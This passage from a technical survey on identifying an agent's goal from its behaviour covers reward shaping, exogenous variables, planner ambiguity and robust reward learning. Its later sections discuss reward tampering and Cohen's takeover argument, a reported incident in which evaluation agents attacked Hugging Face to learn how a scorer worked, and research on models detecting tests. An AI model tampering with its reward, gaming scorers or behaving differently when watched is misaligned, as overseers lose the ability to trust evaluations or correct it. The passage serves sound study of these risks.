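where $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ falls with more data and more diverse tasks, and $\zeta$ depends on how well the network can represent the expert. The bound is loose. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, an $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.0001 and a $\zeta$ of 0, it still allows a loss of 2.8 out of a possible 10. In four simulated environments, more training tasks generally improved imitation, mainly in the two more complex ones, while more data from the new task helped only marginally.

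Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a practical way to measure task diversity before training. In the linear case, $\nu$ depends on the true heads, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

### Features for goals

A diverse set of tasks determines which features a goal can use, but data from the new task are still needed to determine each feature's weight.

Suppose a designer trains a mouse on many maze tasks, some of which reward reaching the cheese and others reaching the corner. A representation that works for all of them has to include both features. The designer then trains a new head to make the mouse go for the cheese, but only in mazes with the cheese in the corner. The two features always coincide there, so a head with all its weight on the corner does just as well as one with all its weight on the cheese. The diverse tasks have made both the intended goal and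 the proxy goal easy to learn, and only a distinguishing level, where the cheese is not in the corner, can separate them.

The bounds on transfer are consistent with this because they limit the average error on the new task's training distribution. Both heads have zero error on that distribution, and the bounds don't cover mazes where the cheese has moved. This is also why a shared representation doesn't exclude features that are spurious in the sense used by the invariance methods. If any training task needs colour, the representation must keep it.

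Diverse tasks can still reduce the number of levels needed to identify the goal. If we ask an agent which of two random routes it prefers, the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a representation that replaces 1,000 inputs with ten features cuts the number of questions about a hundredfold.

Many of the earlier results on inferring rewards also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and pretraining on diverse tasks could supply those features. Zhang and colleagues point out that linear heads determine a linear representation only up to an invertible change of coordinates. For example, the network might learn fat plus salt, fat minus salt, and sugar plus fat, rather than fat, salt and sugar separately. Any weighted sum of the original features is also a weighted sum of the learned ones, so the mouse's possible goals stay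 the same. But an observer can't assume that the weight on a learned feature has a simple meaning, such as a liking for sugar.

### Many goals in one environment

Varying an agent's goals within a single environment reveals something else, namely how much the agent has learned about that environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned the transition probabilities. They consider an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as "reach the cheese, then the door", and acts on it. For every goal with up to $n$ steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ of any transition to within

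$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible outcomes. For example, an examiner who wants to know how often a door opens can ask a mouse to try it 100 times and get through either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The mouse must commit to one option with its first action. A competent mouse picks the more likely option, so the examiner can estimate how often the door opens by varying the threshold. The proof needs only about $n$ such simple goals.

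If the door opens half the time, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent with $n$ = 101 and $\delta$ = 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability about as accurately if $n$ is 1,001. Errors are larger relative to the probability for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error can be almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know any of the probabilities.

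Their experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the length of the goals at which the agents did well on average. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state.

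Richens and colleagues compare their result to Amin and Singh's work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer who knows the environments can identify an agent's reward by watching it act in several of them. In their own result, the observer knows the agent's goals instead and can identify the environment by watching the agent pursue several of those goals.

An agent also needs less knowledge to do well at many goals in one environment than to adapt to new environments. Suppose a lamp and a bell always come on together. An agent can plan perfectly well in that environment without knowing whether the lamp triggers the bell or the bell triggers the lamp, but it needs to know once someone disconnects one of them.

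The theorem doesn't identify the agent's own goal, because the examiner supplies a goal with every question. Two mice could have the same accurate knowledge of a maze and carry out every request equally well, yet one might go to the cheese and the other to the corner when nobody gives them a goal.

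## Ambiguities that no change of environment removes

Some differences between reward functions do not affect what an agent does in any environment. Most of them are harmless to an observer who only wants to predict or reproduce behaviour, but they can do harm when the observer uses the reward for something else.

### Units and constants

The units of a reward start to matter when someone combines several rewards, for example to decide where to put the cheese for two mice. If the observer has inflated one mouse's rewards tenfold, the cheese will nearly always go where that mouse prefers.

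Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if every policy collects the constant equally often, but policies may not do so when the agent can end the session. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the session, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A mouse one step away should take the cheese. If we add 0.2 to the reward for every step, taking the cheese gives 1.2, but wandering forever gives a discounted total of $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, so the mouse avoids the cheese.

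Watching the mouse in such a session would reveal the constant, but other kinds of feedback may not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who compare short clips of behaviour by total reward. When the clips are the same length, the constant cancels out, so the comparisons contain no information about it, even in tasks where it changes the best policy.

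### Potential shaping

A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces a reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Cao and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with showing in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. To see why, add up the extra terms along any route $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

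The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on the first step and loses the same amount on the second. The potentials of later states cancel in the same way, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so comparisons between policies are unaffected.

The terms in this sum cancel along each route separately, so the transition probabilities don't appear in it. If rewards depend on the state, the action and the next state, changing the dynamics without changing the discount factor cannot reveal the potential. Adding a constant $k$ to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is $-k/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

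In the two-room example, the two mice's rewards differ by potential shaping. At a discount factor of 0.5, the reward for going through the door is the cheese reward shaped by a potential of 2 in the cheese room and 0 in the empty room. For example, entering the cheese room gives a reward of $0 + 0.5\times2 - 0 = 1$, and leaving it gives $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$.

A second environment can expose the potential if rewards depend only on the state and the action. Suppose the mouse earns its reward for trying the door, whether or not it gets through. The payment of 1 for trying to enter is right for a door that always opens. If the door jams half the time, the expected potential after an attempt is 1 instead of 2, and the correct shaping term would be 0.5. The mouse still receives 1, so it tries the door too often for a mouse that likes cheese. In general, shaping terms fitted to transition probabilities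 $P^1$ leave an error of

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl(P^1(s'\mid s,a) - P^2(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\Phi(s')$$

in an environment with probabilities $P^2$. This error can differ between actions and so change behaviour.

The observer has to know what the agent's reward can depend on. If a mouse is rewarded for getting through the door, an observer who wrongly assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action would confidently conclude that the mouse likes cheese.

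Changing the discount factor works for both kinds of reward, because the terms cancel only if the $\gamma$ in the shaping formula matches the one the agent uses. If the agent uses $\gamma'$ instead, the extra return is

$$-\Phi(s_0) - (\gamma'-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The agent acts as though $(\gamma'-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ were subtracted from its reward for every step that ends in state $s'$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the mouse that likes the door in effect loses $0.4\times2 = 0.8$ of reward for each step that ends in the cheese room. This cancels most of the 0.9 by which a mouse that likes cheese would prefer to go there.

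Potential shaping is therefore harmless until someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount factor. It can also do harm if reaching certain states ends the episode, because the shaping terms then no longer cancel completely and the agent gains by finishing in a state with high potential.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

Even changing the discount factor doesn't reveal a potential that depends only on the weather. The agent still loses $(\gamma'-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ in reward at each step, but its actions can't change that amount.

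Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the action or the rest of the state. It may affect everything else, and it may behave differently in different environments. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

A small example shows why. Suppose the mouse with two rooms also sees whether it is raining, and we add $b$ to its reward for every step that begins in the rain, in either room and whatever it does. Its return then rises by

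$$b\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(\text{rain at step } t \mid \text{weather at the start}).$$

This expression doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy gains the same amount from a given start, and the mouse's choices don't change. This holds for every discount factor, door and climate. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, a rainy start is worth $b$ more than a dry one if each step's weather is independent, and about $2.2b$ more if the weather stays the same 80% of the time. The difference is the same in both rooms, so it never affects which room the mouse prefers.

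The mouse now has four states, so two environments would need a rank of 7 to pass the rank test. The bonus for rain adds a second combination of columns that equals zero, which limits the rank to 6. A variable with 20 possible values would leave 20 separate constants undetermined.

This ambiguity is harmless while the agent cannot control the variable. If someone gives the mouse a lever that makes it rain, $b$ determines whether the mouse pulls it, and the observer's earlier observations do not help predict whether it will. Watching the mouse with the lever would reveal $b$, but the weather would then no longer be exogenous.

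Rolland and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 grid where wind pushes the agent one extra square at each step. The state includes the current wind direction, and the probabilities of the wind directions differed between experts. Each additional expert up to the fourth reduced the ambiguity, which then stayed the same, and the reward was never identified. But a policy trained on the reward inferred from four experts was optimal under a new distribution of winds.

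They conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. The grid has 400 states for 100 squares, which implies four directions. This fits the conjecture, since any probability distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four independent ones, so a fifth wind distribution adds nothing new.

In their model of an investing firm, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification, so the value functions could vary in 248 independent ways rather than one. The state combines 20 levels of capital, which the firm controls, with 20 levels of productivity, which it doesn't. The productivity levels account for only 20 of the 248 ways, so most of the ambiguity must have other causes, perhaps that the two environments were too similar.

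Rolland and colleagues removed all of the ambiguity by assuming that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three known features: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. This added three unknown weights to the 800 unknown values, and the enlarged matrix had rank 803, the highest possible. The calculation recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. It did not even leave an added constant undetermined, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state.

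This result depends heavily on the assumption. If the firm also valued high productivity for its own sake, it would behave the same way, and the calculation would return the same three weights. Adding productivity to the list of features would not help, because its weight, like the mouse's bonus for rain, would be impossible to identify.

### Goals and ways of planning

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann, who drop this assumption, describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the policy. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, at least four explanations fit:

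- It likes cheese and always takes the best action.
- It hates cheese and always takes the worst action.
- It has no goal, and its planner produces this behaviour for any reward.
- It earns a reward for each action it happens to take and looks only one step ahead.

All four predict the same behaviour in every maze, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the true goal. The second is the first with two signs reversed. The third and fourth need only a description of the behaviour, which any program containing the true goal and planner can compute. A program for either is therefore at most slightly longer than one for the true goal and planner, and it may be shorter.

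This ambiguity can do more harm than the others, because someone who wanted to help the mouse and believed the second explanation would take the cheese away.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result about people who choose between pairs of options. In its model, the log odds of choosing an option are the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default that favours one option regardless of reward. If an attentive person picks A over B 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1. A may be worth 1 more than B with no default, or 1 less with a default of 2 in A's favour. More choices of the same kind can't distinguish between these cases.

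In this model, if there are no defaults, the option that a person chooses more often must have the higher reward, but attention still makes it impossible to tell how much higher.

Similar restrictions can help with the mouse. An observer might assume that mice dislike electric shocks and plan to avoid them the same way they plan to reach cheese. A mouse that always takes the worst action would walk into the shock, so a single maze with an avoidable shock can rule out that explanation. The observer can't derive this assumption from the behaviour alone, and even with it, can't rule out a mouse that avoids shocks out of habit.

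Economists often make assumptions of this kind. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tennis players who earn 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Since the reward is known, their choice of serve can reveal their beliefs about their chances, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Other researchers assume that beliefs are correct and restrict the reward, which lets them identify the discount factor. The survey adds that experiments in different environments may help identification.

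An assumption about planning is rarely exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe necessary and sufficient conditions under which the standard methods can tolerate an error in this assumption.

### Acting well under every remaining reward

An observer who can't shrink the consistent set any further can look for a decision that is acceptable under every reward in it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to choose the decision $x$ that achieves

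$$\min_x \max_r L(r,x),$$

where $r$ ranges over the consistent set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose we want to estimate how much better one policy is than another. If the difference lies between $m$ and $M$ for all rewards consistent with the feedback, the best estimate is the midpoint, $(m+M)/2$, which is wrong by at most $(M-m)/2$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an algorithm can estimate $m$ and $M$ with polynomial data and computation, provided some reward satisfies all the feedback by a positive margin.

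In their example, a simulated person named Alice likes the balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road to different degrees. After six pieces of feedback, her preference for always steering right over always steering left could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Estimating it at the midpoint, 0.2, gives an error of at most 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback, which here could give an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers, and an observer who picked a single reward wouldn't notice this.

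A bonus for rain doesn't widen the range, because it changes the returns of both policies equally. Uncertainty about the planner can make the method useless. If the observer also allows for agents that always take the worst action, the negative of every consistent reward is also consistent. The range is then symmetric around zero, and the answer is always 0.

Choosing a whole policy this way is harder. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that worst-case policies can be too cautious and hard to compute. The worst-case loss is also infinite unless the observer limits the size of the rewards, and that limit is arbitrary. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimize the average loss, which amounts to planning with the average of the consistent rewards.

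The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that even weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some expert policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. With weights that treat all policies alike, the average reward for an entropy-regularized expert is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to units and a constant. Positive and negative potentials cancel in the average, leaving the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when the unknown value function is zero everywhere.

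For the mouse observed at a discount factor of 0.5, the averaged reward function gives 0.5 for each action that favours the cheese room and 0 for the others, which is halfway between liking cheese and liking the door. An entropy-regularized agent with this reward heads for the cheese room 62.2% of the time at every discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the correct figure is 71.1% for one mouse and 52.5% for the other, so averaging limits the error but only reproduces the behaviour already observed.

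Lazzati and Metelli found similar behaviour in simulations. They inferred a reward in one grid and used it in another where every directional action moved the agent the opposite way. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited.

A decision that is safe under every remaining reward may also have to be worked out again for each new environment. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of what people value does. Suppose the true weights $u$ and the estimated weights $\hat u$ both have length 1, and the options can be any such list of non-negative weights. The best option is $u$ itself, with a value of 1, and someone who relies on the estimate chooses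 $\hat u$ and loses

$$1 - u\cdot\hat u = \tfrac12\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2.$$

To keep this loss below $\varepsilon^2/2$ whatever the true weights are, the observer must estimate them to within $\varepsilon$. With options this varied, a decision is safe only if the observer has nearly identified the reward.

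## Differences that training cannot stage or score

A bonus for rain never affects what a mouse does while the mouse can't control the weather. Other wrong goals would change its behaviour in situations that could easily occur, but training can't exclude them because it either never creates those situations or gives the wrong reward in them.

### The reward signal and what it measures

Designers can't reward an outcome directly, so they measure it and reward the measurement. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider both the outcome and the measurement as possible goals, test which one earns reward, and take control of the measurement.

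Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and software turns the camera's image into the agent's reward. The reward could be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera, and the agent's past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well.

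The agent can test the camera hypothesis by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent adopts the hypothesis. Its best long-term plan is then to permanently control what is in front of the camera and stop anyone from interfering, which in Cohen's view means taking over the world.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by DeepMind researchers, sets out the seven assumptions the argument needs. The table adds cases where these assumptions can fail, most of them from Cohen himself.

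| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent plans over the long term in an unknown environment | Models trained only by supervised learning |
| It identifies possible goals at least as well as a human | Agents for narrow tasks that never have to work out what earns reward |
| It seeks information rationally when uncertain | An agent that judges every plan by its worst plausible result |
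| It has no strong bias towards the outcome over the measurement | Chess programs, for which "win the game" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, if its task ends before the door opens |
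| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | No exception given |

The survey calls the assumption about long-term planning non-obvious and finds the case for catastrophic consequences brief. It also objects that the argument assumes the agent will try to maximize reward, when the agent might have learned a different goal through misgeneralization.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward in training without having this preference. The essay is about common training methods in which rewards directly adjust the network, which need not observe them.

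Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to discover what counts as success in each one. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and could interfere with that observation. This reply depends on the agent still receiving such evidence after training. Without that evidence, an agent can't run the experiment with the paper, though Cohen expects such an agent to be of limited use in some settings.

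The objections concern which goal an agent will acquire, but neither they nor varying the world removes the ambiguity in the data. Suppose a camera gives the mouse a reward of 1 for every step that ends on something that looks like cheese. The designer adds a maze with a photograph of cheese one step to the right and real cheese eight steps to the left. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mouse earns a discounted total of 10 by going to the photograph and staying there, and 4.8 by doing the same with the real cheese.

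This maze distinguishes the two goals, but the wrong one earns more reward. An adversary that looks for high regret would calculate regret from the same camera, so it would assign a regret of 5.2 to the mouse that goes to the cheese and zero to the mouse that goes to the photograph. Both goals stay in the consistent set if the mazes have no photographs, but adding photographs can exclude the intended goal.

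The designer could press a button to cancel the reward whenever something fools the camera. Cohen points out that the agent's data would then fit a new measurement, "what the camera shows unless someone presses the button". But this measurement is more complicated than the camera image alone, and enough corrections might give the agent a strong bias towards the outcome instead. Cohen leaves open whether this would work.

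An impossible task can also separate the outcome from the measurement, because the agent can pass only by interfering with the scoring. In July 2026, many agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI had been given impossible tasks by mistake. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

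Agents that pursue a score would behave this way, but the incident doesn't prove that these agents had that goal. They may have thought the user wanted a passing score. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

### Cues that appear only in deployment

Suppose every training maze is in a windowless laboratory. One mouse always goes to the cheese. Another does so under artificial light but goes to the corner in daylight. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are their policies and $\Lambda_T$ is the training distribution, then

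$$V(\pi;\Lambda_T) = \sum_{\theta\text{ without daylight}} \Lambda_T(\theta)\,V(\pi;\theta) = \sum_{\theta\text{ without daylight}} \Lambda_T(\theta)\,V(\pi';\theta) = V(\pi';\Lambda_T).$$

The two mice act identically in every level that contributes to the sum. Adding levels, improving the reward function or having an adversary pick the levels can't change this unless some available level has daylight.

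Making training resemble deployment reduces the problem by an amount we can calculate. Suppose no level is more than $K$ times as likely in deployment as in training, and the policy's average regret in training is at most $\varepsilon$. Regret is never negative, so

$$\sum_\theta \Lambda_D(\theta)\,G(\pi;\theta) \le K\sum_\theta \Lambda_T(\theta)\,G(\pi;\theta) \le K\varepsilon.$$

If all deployment mazes and a fifth of training mazes have daylight, and the mazes are otherwise alike, $K$ is 5. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 then limits the loss in deployment to 0.1. If only 1% of training mazes have daylight, $K$ is 100 and the bound guarantees nothing.

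The designer has to reproduce every cue that a policy might respond to, including those nobody has thought of. Some cues are also hard to fake. For example, a simulated bank transfer moves no money, and training can't include real news published after it ends.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

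Recognition this accurate would be enough to cause trouble. If a policy misbehaves only when a situation looks enough like deployment, and loses 0.8 each time, then with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 it can mistake at most 2.5% of training situations for deployment. If its ratings of training and deployment situations are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.89 would let it recognize deployment 41% of the time, for an average loss of 0.33 there. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would recognize deployment 17% of the time and lose 0.13 on average.

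Li and colleagues measured only what models can do when asked. They did not test whether the models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Their deployment transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's real traffic, and they had to assume the models answered honestly.

Models' internal activations provide further evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use them to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering activations related to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour, so at least some models do use it.

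Developers can also check how often a model mentions being tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. This is some evidence that the evaluations were realistic, but the report cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

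A model that recognizes a test and behaves well may have the intended goal, or it may behave well because it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that a model can therefore appear safer than it is. A model can also appear less safe than it is if it behaves badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences. Even a clear difference in behavior between tests and deployment wouldn't establish a hidden goal. For example, the mouse that goes to the corner in daylight may never have learned what to do in those conditions.

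### Wrong rewards on distinguishing levels

Levels that distinguish between goals help only if the reward is correct in them, which the guarantee for minimax regret also assumes. For example, the reward could be wrong in half of these levels, giving 1 for going to the corner and 0 for going to the cheese, and do the opposite in the other half.

If the mouse can't see which levels have the wrong reward, going to the cheese and going to the corner each earn an average of 0.5 on distinguishing levels. The two goals earn the same in training, however many of these levels the designer adds. If the reward were missing on half of these levels instead of wrong, the other half would still favour the cheese.

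More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\eta$ the fraction of them with the reward reversed. The mouse that goes to the cheese earns $\alpha(1-\eta)$ on these levels and the mouse that goes to the corner earns $\alpha\eta$, so the advantage of the intended goal is

$$\alpha(1-2\eta).$$

Training excludes the corner policy only if this is more than $\varepsilon$, which is 0.02 in the table. The last column gives a number of random distinguishing levels large enough that, by Hoeffding's inequality, most of them will have the right reward with 95% confidence.

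| Distinguishing levels with the reward reversed | Share of training they must exceed | Number that is enough for a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 |
| 25% | 4% | 24 |
| 45% | 20% | About 600 |
| 50% | No share is enough | No number is enough |

The result is worse if the mouse can see where the reward is wrong. Suppose the reward is reversed whenever the cheese is in the right half of the maze. The best policy in training is then to go to the cheese when it is on the left and to the corner when the cheese is on the right. If distinguishing levels make up 10% of training, a mouse that always goes to the cheese falls 0.05 short of this policy. That shortfall exceeds an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, so the intended behaviour no longer counts as trained.

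Minimax regret is especially sensitive to such errors. If the mouse can't see which rewards are wrong, going to the cheese has a regret of 1 on any level with a reversed reward, even if only one level in a thousand has one. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret therefore goes to each place half the time. Training on average return would still favour the cheese, because most of the rewards are right.

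Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and encourage safe behaviour there, instead of trusting the reward.

### Asking an expert

An agent that can't learn the right behaviour in advance could ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put in 1,000 levels where the coin could be elsewhere. When it asked for help, an expert agent trained on such levels chose its next action.

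In the first experiments, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities suggested it was unsure. Asking improved its results with all five measures of uncertainty, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place.

Detecting unusual images or unusual activity inside the network worked better than relying on action probabilities. But asking the expert at random times worked about as well as detection, and significantly better than relying on action probabilities. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random brought in the expert earlier in the level, before the agent could make a mistake.

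They then trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than any other method. The policy given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the original agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. This suggests that the agent's network didn't represent the coin at all, in which case no method based on those features could detect that the coin had moved.

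The experiments included no penalty in the reward for using the expert's time and compared methods by how often they asked for help. They also relied on an expert that knew the test levels well. Outside a game, a person may find an unfamiliar situation as confusing as the agent does.

### Acting cautiously where goals disagree

An agent can also choose actions that are acceptable under every goal consistent with its training, as Lazzati and Metelli propose for inferred rewards. Suppose the cheese is one step to the left in the corridor and the corner is one step to the right. A mouse that doesn't know which to reach can pick a side at random, which gives an expected return of 5 under either goal. If it can ask an expert and doing so lowers its return by less than 5, asking is better under both goals.

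Cohen's pessimistic agent applies a similar rule to hypotheses about the reward. It considers many hypotheses that fit its past observations fairly well and judges each plan by the one that predicts the lowest reward for that plan. Suppose the magic box shows 0.6. Useful work would raise the number to 0.7, while holding up a paper with a 1 written on it would show the camera a 1.

| Plan | Reward if the box counts | Reward if the camera counts | Average | Worst case |
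|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold up the paper | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An agent that considers both hypotheses equally likely and maximizes its average reward would hold up the paper. The pessimistic agent does the useful work, so it never runs the experiment that would exclude the box hypothesis.

This protection works only if the agent's hypotheses include the intended goal. If its network doesn't represent the coin, "get the coin" can't be one of them. Cohen also told Hear This Idea that he was finding it hard to make pessimistic agents run efficiently in practice.

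Even when caution works as intended, the agent will reject some new plans that would have done good, because it must consider enough hypotheses that at least one predicts a poor result for any drastic new plan.
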